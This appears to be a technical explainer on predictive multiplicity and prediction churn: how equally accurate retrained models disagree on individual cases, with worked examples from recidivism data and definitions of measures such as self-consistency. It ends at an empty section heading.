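# Predictive multiplicity and prediction churn: when equally accurate retrained models disagree

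## What it means for equally accurate models to disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models solve the same prediction problem about equally well but give conflicting predictions for some inputs. Prediction churn, a related measure, is the share of inputs on which two models, often the old and new versions of one system, give different outputs. Researchers have found such conflicts in lending, criminal justice, chemistry and image recognition. These conflicts matter most when the output decides something about a person, because accuracy gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

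*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a simple example from criminal justice. It uses 5,380 records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The paper fitted a linear classifier, which adds up points for features such as age, sex and number of prior offences, and predicts rearrest if the total is high enough. This classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the records used to fit it and 33.4% of new ones. It predicted rearrest for one person in the data, but a second linear classifier, with the same two error rates to one decimal place, predicted no rearrest for that person. The two classifiers weight features differently, and being 25 or under adds half a point in one and more than ten points in the other. A third classifier, with an error rate about one percentage point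 higher, also predicted no rearrest for this person, and it disagreed with the first on 15.1% of the people in the test data.

### Training, seeds and thresholds

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of past examples with recorded correct answers, or labels. To estimate how the model will do on new cases, developers keep some examples out of training and measure the share of them it gets right. This share is the held-out accuracy.

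Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and convert it to "yes" or "no" using a decision threshold, usually 0.5 by default. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, base the threshold on how bad each kind of error is, so a lender who thinks a false "yes" is three times as bad as a false "no" would set it at 0.75. The threshold is one reason small differences between models have large effects. If two models score a loan applicant at 0.49 and 0.51, their estimates hardly differ, but with a threshold of 0.5 only the second score leads to approval.

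Training also involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights and processes its training examples in random order. Many recipes add dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. A number called the seed fixes all these choices, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. Running the same recipe again with another seed or another sample of training data gives a retrained model.

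Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100. When initial weights, example order and dropout all varied, the networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, averaged 86.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on a dataset of clothing images and up to 1.8 points on small tabular datasets. A developer who published the accuracy of one of the image networks would have reported almost the same figure with a different seed.

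Once trained, an ordinary classifier always gives the same input the same answer. Chance affects which model the developer gets from training.

### The retraining probability of a single input

The retraining probability p(x) is the share of models that output "yes" on input x across many runs of the recipe with different seeds. If p(x) is 1 or 0, the seed makes no difference to the output on x. If it is 0.5, a retrained model is equally likely to output "yes" or "no".

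In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) formally describe the output of a randomly trained yes/no classifier on a fixed input as a Bernoulli variable, a weighted coin flip whose weight depends on the input. They studied training methods that add random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. In a small synthetic problem, they trained 5,000 models on the same data, varying only this noise. Every model classified at least 72% of the test cases correctly, but for some inputs about half the models output "yes" and half "no". Without the noise, this problem has a single best model, so the disagreement came entirely from the noise.

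Cooper and colleagues varied the data instead. They trained 100 logistic regression models on bootstrap resamples of the COMPAS training data, which are drawn with replacement from the original set to imitate fresh samples. All 100 models predicted that one test individual would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another. With random forests, the researchers found similarly even splits on nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases.

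Marx and colleagues found their contradictory classifier by having an optimisation program search for the most accurate linear classifier that would reverse the answer for that one person, rather than by retraining. Their example proves that an equally accurate model with the opposite answer exists, but an ordinary training recipe might return such a model half the time or practically never. Only p(x) for a stated recipe can show how often it would.

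Average accuracy doesn't reveal p(x) because it counts errors without regard to whose cases they fall on. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes/no cases. Every model from recipe A gets the same 800 right and the same 200 wrong. Every model from recipe B gets a fixed 600 right and has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 400. Both recipes average 80% accuracy. A single B model typically lands within about one point of that average, a difference few developers would notice. But two A models never disagree, while two B models disagree on about 200 cases.

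Real recipes can look a lot like B. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained a small neural network on ten bootstrap resamples of each of nine chemistry datasets and compared all 45 pairs of the resulting models. Depending on the dataset, two models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, and they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The datasets are small, with 304 to 4,658 training molecules, and more data might reduce the disagreement. But there is little evidence of this across the nine datasets, since 15.2% of predictions still changed on the largest.

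### Variance, bias and noise

Statisticians divide prediction error into variance, bias and noise. Disagreement among retrained models is variance at a single input. It is zero when p(x), the share of retrained models that predict the positive class, is 0 or 1, and greatest when p(x) is 0.5.

Bias is error that retraining does not remove. If every retrained model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, p(x) is 0 and the models all agree, but they are all wrong. Cooper and colleagues state that their measure of agreement, self-consistency (the probability that two models from the same learning process agree on an input), gives no direct information about accuracy.

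Labels are noisy because two people with identical records can have different outcomes, one rearrested and the other not. Any classifier that sees only the records must err on one of them, even if every retrained model gives the same answer. A p(x) near 0.5 therefore does not mean that the person has an even chance of being rearrested. A training recipe could score someone at 0.6 in every run. The model's answer would then be certain, since p(x) would be 1, but the outcome would still be very uncertain.

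Predictive multiplicity is also not quite the same as textbook variance. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) describe variance as sensitivity to the training sample, and multiplicity as differences among the models good enough for a developer to deploy, whichever choice in the pipeline produced them.

### Four classifiers, each right three times in four

Marx and colleagues constructed an example small enough to check by hand. It has 100 points, with 25 at each combination of two features that take the value 0 or 1. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is 1. A linear classifier draws one straight line and answers "yes" on one side of it. No straight line can separate the two "yes" combinations from the two "no" combinations, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, and four classifiers reach that limit.

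| Features | Correct answer | Classifier a | Classifier b | Classifier c | Classifier d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| (0,1) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (1,0) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1,1) | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each of the four classifiers gets a different combination wrong, so each is right on 75 of the 100 points. Any two of them disagree on the 50 points in the two combinations that one of them gets wrong. All 100 points receive conflicting predictions from some pair, because for each point one classifier is wrong and the other three are right. In the terms that Marx and colleagues introduced, discrepancy (the largest share of predictions that switching to one other model can change) is 50%, and ambiguity (the share of inputs whose prediction changes under at least one rival model) is 100%.

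More test data would not break the tie, since a fresh sample with the same proportions would again give each classifier 75% accuracy. The example has no label noise. Each classifier errs because a straight line cannot express the rule, and the four disagree because they are equally accurate but err on different points. Whether the error counts as bias or variance depends on the recipe. If a recipe returned classifier a on every run, it would always get the (1,1) points wrong, which is bias. If it instead returned each classifier a quarter of the time, the error would be variance: p(x) would be 0.75 for the "yes" combinations and 0.25 for the others, and a majority vote of the four would get every point right. The vote works because the classifiers err on different points, but real models often share their errors.

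### Where the terms come from

The oldest of the terms is the Rashomon effect. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) took it from a Japanese film in which witnesses to one incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman meant that a class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same error. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations will usually fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman had also retrained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He worried that this made the data hard to explain, since each solution gives a different account of which variables matter. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds that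 statisticians who try to model how data arose would be unable to determine which model generated them.

Marx and colleagues coined "predictive multiplicity" in 2020 for cases where equally accurate models make different predictions for some individuals, so that people's outcomes depend on which model is chosen. Models can also imply different explanations of the data while making the same prediction for every individual, in which case the choice affects nobody's outcome. They introduced the term because developers now build many models purely for prediction, in fields such as lending where the predictions affect people. They measured the conflicts over all models in a chosen class whose error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's error, which later work mostly calls the Rashomon set.

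Prediction churn has a more practical origin, in companies that keep replacing their models. Prastalo and Jablonka credit the term to 2016 work by Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) applied it to any change in predictions after a network is retrained with minor changes or none, and described the difficulty this causes when a company launches a new version inside an existing service. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) still described academic work on the problem as scarce. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), by Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, connected churn to predictive multiplicity by treating the models in the Rashomon set as candidates to replace the one in service and studying how much churn to expect from the replacement.

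D'Amour and colleagues brought the term "underspecification" into this literature in 2020. It describes a training pipeline that can return many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere, for instance on patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. Because the held-out examples may not reveal these differences, researchers look for them with stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe such behaviour.

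The terminology is not fully settled. Ganesh and colleagues found 80 papers that engaged closely with multiplicity, and they list "set of good models", "competing models" and "ε-level set" among the other names for the Rashomon set.

### Retraining randomness and sampling randomness

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model with fixed weights can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this intended randomness, which the user can turn off by always taking the most probable token, from variation caused by hardware and software, which remains even then. Both differ from retraining randomness, which comes from producing a new set of weights.

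If a language model answers "yes" to a question in 60 of 100 samples, the 60% describes only that one model. Estimating p(x) requires defining a model's answer, perhaps as the majority over many samples, then retraining the model with other seeds and counting how many of the retrained models answer "yes".

The two kinds of randomness are also connected, because the training seed changes the distribution a model samples from. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities converged early in training and then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in the larger models, but never in the smaller ones.

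Published error bars often cover only one source of variation. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports the spread across fresh samples from fixed models and warns that this does not measure uncertainty across training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolated the variation from training by fine-tuning a model repeatedly with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed, and always taking the most probable token. Chance in which 1,000 questions the benchmark contained would account for about 3.4 points either way, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

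*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of models that generate graphs, crossed two training seeds with five sampling seeds and found that the shift between training seeds stayed within the spread from sampling. Two training seeds are too few to show that retraining hardly matters for such models, but the crossed design is the right one because it lets an experimenter estimate each source of variation separately.

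### The order of the work

Measuring how much a model's answers depend on an arbitrary choice starts with choosing which models to compare. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that arbitrariness can come from the Rashomon set but also from variation in the training data or the learning procedure, and each source gives different numbers. The next steps are to measure how often the models conflict and on whom, and to diagnose why those inputs have a p(x) far from 0 and 1. Stress tests can then reveal differences that the held-out data cannot. A developer who later updates the model has to keep needless changes out of the new version. Some conflicts will remain, and somebody has to decide those cases and justify the decision to the person concerned.

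## Choosing which models to compare

How often models disagree depends on which models a researcher compares. They can compare an old version with its successor, compare a sample of retrained models with each other, or search the whole Rashomon set for models that contradict a reference model. The results can differ several-fold on the same data because each comparison measures a different kind of disagreement.

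A company about to replace a model can find out how many customers will get a different answer by comparing the two versions on recent inputs. This requires no labels or accuracy tolerance, because churn counts every changed answer, right or wrong. But the result applies only to that pair of models, and it doesn't separate the effects of the newer data, different settings and different seed that the new version usually has. If the developer also retrains the old model on the same data and settings with a new seed, the churn between the original and the retrained model gives an idea of how many answers would have changed by chance alone.

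We can estimate p(x), the share of training runs that give the positive output for x, from a sample of retrained models. This sample is suitable when, for example, a rejected applicant might ask whether the lender would have decided differently if it had retrained its model with the same data and procedure.

Searching the Rashomon set answers the wider question of whether any model about as good as the deployed one would give this person the other answer. The set includes models that the recipe would almost never return. Retraining can also return models that perform too badly to belong to the set, as Ganesh and colleagues point out, so a researcher who uses retraining to explore the set has to check each model's error and discard the poor ones.

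### What can change from one run to the next

Developers make many decisions before they have a model. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, list preprocessing, model family, hyperparameters, random seeds, evaluation method and the rule for when to stop training. Hyperparameters are settings the developer fixes in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Each decision has several plausible options, which give different models.

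Not all of these belong in a study of arbitrariness. Ganesh and colleagues separate choices that developers make knowing their effect, choices they make by convention, and arbitrary choices such as the seed. A lender that uses a simple model so that its staff can explain refusals has a reason to leave neural networks out of the comparison, but copying a learning rate from a tutorial is no reason to hold that rate fixed. Ganesh and colleagues add that most real choices mix the three, so deciding what to vary takes judgement, and a study should state which choices it varies.

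Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how often neural networks disagree when different sources of randomness in training vary. They trained a 14-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source, holding the other sources fixed. On average, two networks disagreed on 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of examples varied, and 10.7% when only the random crops and flips of the training images varied. When all the sources varied together, the figure was still 10.7%.

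One of the sources Summers and Dinneen tested was cuDNN, a low-level software library for running neural networks on graphics cards, which is faster because it isn't exactly repeatable. In one test, the lack of repeatability changed the result of a single operation by 0.003%, yet it alone made two networks disagree on 10.5% of the images. No seed controls this variation, so a developer who fixes every seed may still get a different model the next time. Developers can only switch it off, which slowed training by about 15%.

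To find out why such different causes had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen trained a network, then trained it again with only one first-layer weight changed by a single bit, the smallest change the computer's number format allows. After three passes through the data, the original was 30.9% accurate and the altered copy 41.3%. Both finished at about 90%. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the models varied roughly as much as under any other source of chance. Training amplifies any difference, however small, so every source that changes the weights causes at least this much variability. Their effects therefore don't add together, and removing one source does little as long as another remains.

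Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let one source of randomness vary, yet final accuracy varied almost as much as when it varied from the start. They also found that two runs of a small language model disagreed on about 17.3% of predictions, whether the initial weights or the random operations during training had varied. In linear models, however, a one-bit change left the whole course of training close to the original, because the error of a linear model has a single lowest point. Disagreement among linear models has to come from other choices, such as the data sample or the hyperparameters.

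In 2026 Apicella and colleagues found that the sources of randomness differ in their effects in some settings. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only the initial weights, only the example order or only the dropout varied. On three tabular datasets, with small networks of two hidden layers, the initial weights mattered most. On a dataset of spoken letters, for instance, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points when the initial weights varied, 1.2 when the order did and 0.9 when dropout did. Varying the initial weights also produced the most conflicting predictions, and varying everything gave much the same results as varying only the initial weights. On the two image datasets the sources differed much less, which fits the 2021 result.

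Apicella and colleagues caution that they used one architecture for tables and another for images, so they cannot say whether the data or the network explains the contrast. They also trained the tabular networks with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the image networks, which may have kept the tabular networks closer to their starting weights, though neither study tested this. For now, the finding that initialisation dominates holds for small networks on tabular data, and it would be a mistake to assume that varying only the initial weights captures all the disagreement between retrained models.

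The same experiments showed that the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights spread the models' accuracy more widely than varying the example order or dropout did, so fewer models came within a given tolerance of the best one. Those few still disagreed more than the larger sets produced by the other two methods.

Changing the data sample is harder to interpret, because a new sample also causes the divergence that a one-bit change does. Some of the disagreement that Prastalo and Jablonka measured between models trained on different bootstrap resamples may come from this divergence. To isolate the effect of the data, an experimenter can train a second pool on unchanged data with different seeds and subtract its disagreement from that of the first pool.

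### Setting the tolerance

A new seed usually changes accuracy only slightly, but new hyperparameters or preprocessing can produce a much worse model. The tolerance ε sets how much worse a model can be and still be included in the comparison. Marx and colleagues add ε to the reference model's error rate on the training data, while others define it as a proportion. For example, *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) includes any model whose risk, or expected error, is at most (1+ε) times the best model's. If the reference model errs on 33% of cases, a 1% tolerance allows an error rate of 34% under the first definition and 33.33% under the second, so a reader comparing studies needs to know which definition each one uses.

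The tolerance ε can be zero, as in the example of four classifiers that were each right three times in four. Marx and colleagues usually set it higher, because a model that does slightly worse in training may do better in use. They choose ε so that the set probably contains the model that would perform best in deployment. They suggest calculating it from a confidence interval for the error on new cases, or from a mathematical bound on the gap between training error and true error.

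The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of test cases. If a classifier errs on 33% of them, the 95% interval for its true error rate extends about 2.8 percentage points either way with 1,100 test cases and about 0.6 points with 23,000. These are roughly the smallest and largest test sets in the study by Marx and colleagues, who reported most of their results at a tolerance of one point. With 1,100 cases, a developer could not distinguish the reference model from a model that is one point worse, but with 23,000 the developer probably could. A fixed tolerance of one point is therefore too strict for the smaller test set and too lax for the larger one.

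A more precise test compares the two models on the same cases. Cases on which they agree cancel out, so the uncertainty about the difference in error depends on how often they disagree. With 1,100 cases, the interval for that difference is about 0.8 points either way if the models disagree on 2% of cases, and about 2.3 points if they disagree on 15%. In a study of multiplicity, the alternative models that would change the most decisions are therefore also the hardest to rule out as less accurate.

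Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, applied the confidence-interval method to medical images. They took networks already trained on general photographs, gave each a new final layer with random weights, and trained 50 copies for each of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. They used the most accurate of each 50 as the reference and calculated the smallest drop in accuracy from it that was statistically significant at the 5% level, using the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Only two of the 1,000 models were significantly less accurate than their reference. Neither was an extreme case, and a developer would probably have missed both without a formal test.

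The result also shows the weakness of the method, which is that failing to detect a difference between models does not show that they are equally good. For one architecture on breast ultrasound images, accuracy differed by up to 16% between copies that the test could not distinguish. With few test images, the interval is wide enough to include models that may be worse, and some of the disagreement then comes from errors that a better model would not make. Lockfisch and colleagues reply, in effect, that the developer cannot know which models those are. Accuracy on the validation images, which developers use to choose a model, was a poor guide to accuracy on the test images.

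Too wide a tolerance also tends to fill the Rashomon set with models that are about as bad as it allows. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the size of a Rashomon set over N decisions is B to the power N, where B rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance ε increases. With 1,000 decisions, raising B from 1.01 to 1.1 would grow the set from about 21,000 members to more than 10 to the power 41. The paper expects nearly all of these members to use up the whole tolerance when N is large. It would be strange to give their predictions the same standing as the best model's.

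A tolerance that is too narrow hides disagreement between models. If the reference model is the only one with its exact error rate, a tolerance of zero leaves it alone in the set, and the measured disagreement is zero. With a very small tolerance, whether a model is included also depends on a few test cases that could easily have gone the other way. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) reports that, when choosing among forecasting models, too little tolerance discards useful alternatives and too much lets in noise. It reports that tolerances from 0.02 to 0.15 worked well, but that range comes from forecasting chaotic systems and probably does not carry over to decisions about people.

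Researchers can report results for a range of tolerances ε instead of choosing one. Marx and colleagues computed their measures for every possible ε and plotted the results, and Apicella and colleagues used ten values between 0.001 and 0.03. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the tolerance. On CIFAR-10, for example, the share of images with conflicting predictions leveled off at about 50% at moderate tolerances.

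The choice of models also depends on whose errors count. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Heilmann and colleagues show that a model can be within tolerance on average across the participants and still fall outside it for one of them. They therefore define one set of models by average performance, another by whether a chosen share of participants accept the model, and a separate set for each participant. The same issue arises for a single hospital or lender whose test data cover several groups of people.

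### Ways to build the set

For linear classifiers on datasets of moderate size, a computer can search the whole set exactly. Marx and colleagues wrote the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record whether the classifier errs on each person or agrees with the reference model. Solving for the classifier that agrees with the reference as rarely as possible, while staying within ε of its error, gives the largest number of predictions that one replacement could change. Finding everyone whose prediction could change takes one problem per person, which is solved for the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite answer. If that classifier's error is within ε of the reference model's, the person's prediction depends on the choice of model.

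This method can prove that no better result exists. The solver keeps narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower limit on the best possible result, and the proof is complete when the two meet. If time runs out first, the limits still give a range that contains the best possible result. Marx and colleagues also had the program minimise the number of errors directly. Most training minimises a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, and a model that is nearly optimal on the substitute may not be nearly optimal on errors.

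Sparse decision trees sort cases with a short series of yes/no questions. If every feature is yes/no and the trees have limited size, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list is possible. Apicella and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Arslan and colleagues that lists such trees from the best score to the worst. A researcher can stop at the first tree that exceeds the tolerance and know that no qualifying tree is missing. As with linear classifiers, the result applies only to the chosen class of models. A person who gets the same prediction from every good small tree might get a different one from a neural network.

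Nobody can list every good neural network. Lockfisch and colleagues note that the number of local minima, weight settings that no small change improves, grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Adversarial weight perturbation is one way to search part of the set. It starts from a trained network and one input, and moves the weights in small steps in the direction that most favours a different answer on that input. The search stops when another step would push the network's loss, the error score that training reduces, past the tolerance. If the answer has changed by then, the researcher has found a good model that disagrees with the original on that input. If it hasn't, such a model may still exist, because the search followed only one path from one starting point.

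Ganesh and colleagues describe two methods that need less computation and also stay near a single trained network. One, by Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, uses the curvature of the loss around the network, which indicates how far the weights can move before performance suffers. The other, by Hsu and colleagues, leaves dropout on after training, so each random choice of switched-off units gives a slightly different model. It keeps the models within the performance limit. Both methods avoid training many networks, but they may miss good models that a different starting point would reach.

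Heilmann and colleagues report that the most common method is plain retraining. A researcher trains models from scratch with different initial weights, keeping those within the tolerance, until there are enough. This works for any kind of model, and the developer could have deployed any of the models kept. However, each model requires a full training run, and the results depend on how many runs the researcher can do. Apicella and colleagues measured this dependence by repeatedly drawing smaller pools from their 100 networks and estimating what share of models fell within tolerance. The typical standard deviation of the estimate was 9.7 percentage points with 10 models and 3.2 with 100. They warn that 100 may not be enough in other settings, and that their pools contain only the good models their training procedure can reach.

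### The 2020 recidivism study

Marx and colleagues used their exact search on eight datasets about people in the American criminal justice system. Two come from the COMPAS records that ProPublica published. The other six come from two Justice Department studies, one covering felony defendants in large urban counties and the other covering prisoners released in 1994.

| Records | Outcome to predict | Number of records | Test error of the best linear classifier |
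|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest for any crime | 5,380 | 33.4% |
| COMPAS | Rearrest for a violent crime | 8,768 | 37.9% |
| Felony defendants, California | Rearrest for any crime | 9,926 | 34.4% |
| Felony defendants, California | Failure to appear in court | 8,738 | 36.3% |
| Released prisoners, California | Rearrest for any offence | 114,522 | 34.2% |
| Released prisoners, California | Rearrest for a drug offence | 96,664 | 36.2% |
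| Released prisoners, New York | Rearrest for any offence | 31,624 | 31.8% |
| Released prisoners, New York | Rearrest for a drug offence | 27,526 | 33.6% |

They balanced each dataset so that half the people had the outcome, and fit the classifiers on 80% of the records. The reference model was the linear classifier with the fewest training errors that the solver could find. This matters because a poorly trained reference model would produce conflicts that better training would remove. They allowed the solver up to six hours to find the reference model and up to six more to compute each of their two measures.

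At a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one rival, depending on the dataset. All eight problems have similar error rates, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone which had the most conflicts. For rearrest on the COMPAS data, at least one rival would change the prediction for 44% of people (the ambiguity), but no single rival would change more than 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), because different rivals change different people's predictions.

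In the COMPAS data on violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants had a prediction that depended on the choice among these models, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. For each person, the search looks for the good classifier that most contradicts the original prediction, so these figures don't measure how many defendants would get a new prediction if somebody retrained the model.

A second criterion may not settle such conflicts. On the COMPAS rearrest data, Marx and colleagues looked within the 1% set for the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other ethnic groups. They found 102 competing models that were also within 1% of the best on that criterion.

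Marx and colleagues then used ordinary tools to fit 1,100 logistic regression models to the same COMPAS data, varying only the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the full search. Both searches used only linear models, but the 1,100 were too alike because each was the best model for some setting of the penalty. They conclude that such a shortcut can detect predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

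### When the models come from more than one method

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, a 2026 preprint, Bhupatiraju found a similar gap when studying algorithms that use gene activity to predict which mature type a developing cell will become. In most datasets nobody observes the true outcome, so there is no test error from which to set a tolerance. Bhupatiraju instead scored each configuration by how smoothly the activity of held-out genes changed along the developmental order it inferred. He ran the reference configuration four times with different seeds to see how much the score varied by chance, then admitted any configuration that was not significantly worse than the reference by more than that amount.

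On 6,000 immune cells from mouse spinal cords, he changed one setting at a time, such as the number of genes used or the seed, in one algorithm. All 24 resulting configurations passed. For 3.8% of cells, at least one configuration assigned a different fate from the reference. Adding 12 configurations of a second algorithm, Palantir, raised this to 20.4%. The larger number of models explains little of the increase, because random selections of 24 configurations from both algorithms still gave 17.3%. With only eight configurations, the result ranged from 0.7% to 20.3% depending on which eight he drew, so two analysts who each ran eight could have reported figures about thirty times apart.

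The effect was even larger when Bhupatiraju changed two settings of the first algorithm at once, with 52.6% of cells receiving conflicting fates. This figure excludes the 51 configurations that gave degenerate results. So adding a second algorithm can reveal conflicts, but a wider search within the first may reveal more.

Bhupatiraju also compared the disagreement between configurations with the disagreement between runs of one configuration that differ only in their seed. The ratio of the first to the second was about 2.2 for the first algorithm. With the second algorithm included and the number of models held equal, it fell to 0.93, because Palantir's answers varied much more from seed to seed. Much of the increase to 20.4% may therefore reflect an unstable algorithm more than a real difference between two methods. The distinction may not matter much to a user who wants to know whether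 a cell's assignment is arbitrary, but it does matter to a developer, who could reduce seed noise by averaging several runs.

A sample of retrained models can easily miss conflicts. If a share q of retrained models would give the other answer on some input, the chance that none of m sampled models does so is (1−q)^m. With q at 5%, ten models will all agree about 60% of the time, and 50 models about 8% of the time. Even if 100 models agree, we can rule out only values of q above about 3%, with 95% confidence. This calculation covers only the models that the recipe can return, not those that a different penalty, algorithm or preprocessing step would produce.

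Models can also all agree because they share an assumption. In a separate test, Bhupatiraju simulated cells that develop along a single path and ran several configurations of the first algorithm on them, without Palantir. The algorithm always divides cells between end points. Its admitted configurations all agreed on the fate of about 97% of the cells, although the cells had no separate fates. In simulations with a real branch, they all agreed on only 55% to 59% of the cells.

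## Measuring how much the models disagree

Researchers can quantify disagreement among the chosen models in several ways. Each method measures something different, and the results can differ widely for the same models. In the table, g and h are any two models, h₀ is the reference model, and p is short for the retraining probability p(x).

| Measure | Question it answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | How many answers change if h replaces g? | Share of inputs with g(x) ≠ h(x) |
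| Self-consistency | If the recipe runs twice, how likely are both models to give this person the same answer? | 1 − 2p(1−p) |
| Ambiguity | How many people would get a different answer from at least one good model? | Share of inputs for which some h in the Rashomon set has h(x) ≠ h₀(x) |
| Discrepancy | How many answers could a single replacement change? | Largest churn between h₀ and any h in the Rashomon set |
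| Viable prediction range | How low and how high could this person's score be? | Smallest to largest h(x) in the Rashomon set |
| Rashomon capacity | How many effectively different outputs could this person get? | 2^C, where C measures how widely the good models' scores spread |

Suppose five models, A to E, judge the same ten people. The correct answer is "yes" for all ten, which simplifies the arithmetic without affecting any of the measures. All five models are right about people 1 to 6 and disagree about the other four.

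| Person | A | B | C | D | E | Share of "yes" | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | no | yes | no | yes | no | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each model makes two errors, so each is 80% accurate.

### Churn and self-consistency

Models A and B disagree on persons 8 and 9, so the churn between them is 20%. A and E give identical answers, so their churn is zero, while C and D disagree on all four contested people, so their churn is 40%. The average over the ten possible pairs is 20%. A developer who compared only one pair could have measured churn anywhere from 0% to 40%.

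The average is easier to interpret through p(x), the probability that a retrained model outputs "yes" for input x. Two independently trained models disagree on x with probability 2p(1−p), because either one can output "yes" while the other outputs "no", and each case has probability p(1−p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. The expected churn between two retrained models on a test set is the average of 2p(1−p) over its inputs. With more than two possible outputs, the probability of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the outputs, so it can exceed 0.5. For example, it is 2/3 when three outputs are equally likely.

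Some papers rescale this quantity. Kulynych and colleagues double it to 4p(1−p), so that it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models split evenly between the two predictions. Depending on the paper, a "disagreement" of 0.4 can therefore mean that two models conflict 40% of the time or 20%.

In one case Kulynych and colleagues could calculate p(x) without any retraining. They trained a logistic regression model and then added random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight to protect privacy. Here p(x) is the probability that the noisy model's raw score for x is above zero. This equals Φ(s/(‖x‖σ)), where s is the raw score without noise, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s equals ‖x‖σ, then p is 0.84 and two noisy models disagree about 27% of the time. More noise gives more privacy but pushes p towards 0.5 for everyone. For most other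 training methods no such formula exists, and researchers have to estimate p by training many models.

Cooper and colleagues estimate self-consistency as the share of pairs of models that agree. If B₀ of B models output "no" and B₁ output "yes", the estimate is 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B−1)). For person 8, three models output "no" and two output "yes", so six of the ten pairs disagree and the estimate is 0.4.

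The true self-consistency for a yes/no output is at least 0.5, since 2p(1−p) is at most 0.5. The estimate can be lower because it compares only different models. Comparing each model with itself too, as though it were a second independent draw, would raise the estimate for person 8 to 0.52. But a model always agrees with itself, so these comparisons would make the recipe look more consistent than it is. Leaving them out makes the estimate correct on average. When p is 0.5, five models all agree in 1 sample out of 16, which gives an estimate of 1. They split four to one in 5 samples out of 16, which gives 0.6, and three to two in the other 10, which gives 0.4, the most common result. These estimates average exactly 0.5. With the 101 models that Cooper and colleagues typically use, the lowest possible estimate is about 0.495.

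Averaged over all ten people, self-consistency is 0.8, which is one minus the mean churn. But six of the ten have a self-consistency of 1, and nobody has a value near 0.8. Because the average does not show this spread, Cooper and colleagues plot the whole distribution. They also compare the distributions for two groups using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which here is the area between the two cumulative curves. For random forests predicting income on a census dataset, the distance between men and women was 0.127, with more arbitrary predictions for men. On the COMPAS data, the curves for the two racial groups were almost the same.

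### Ambiguity and discrepancy

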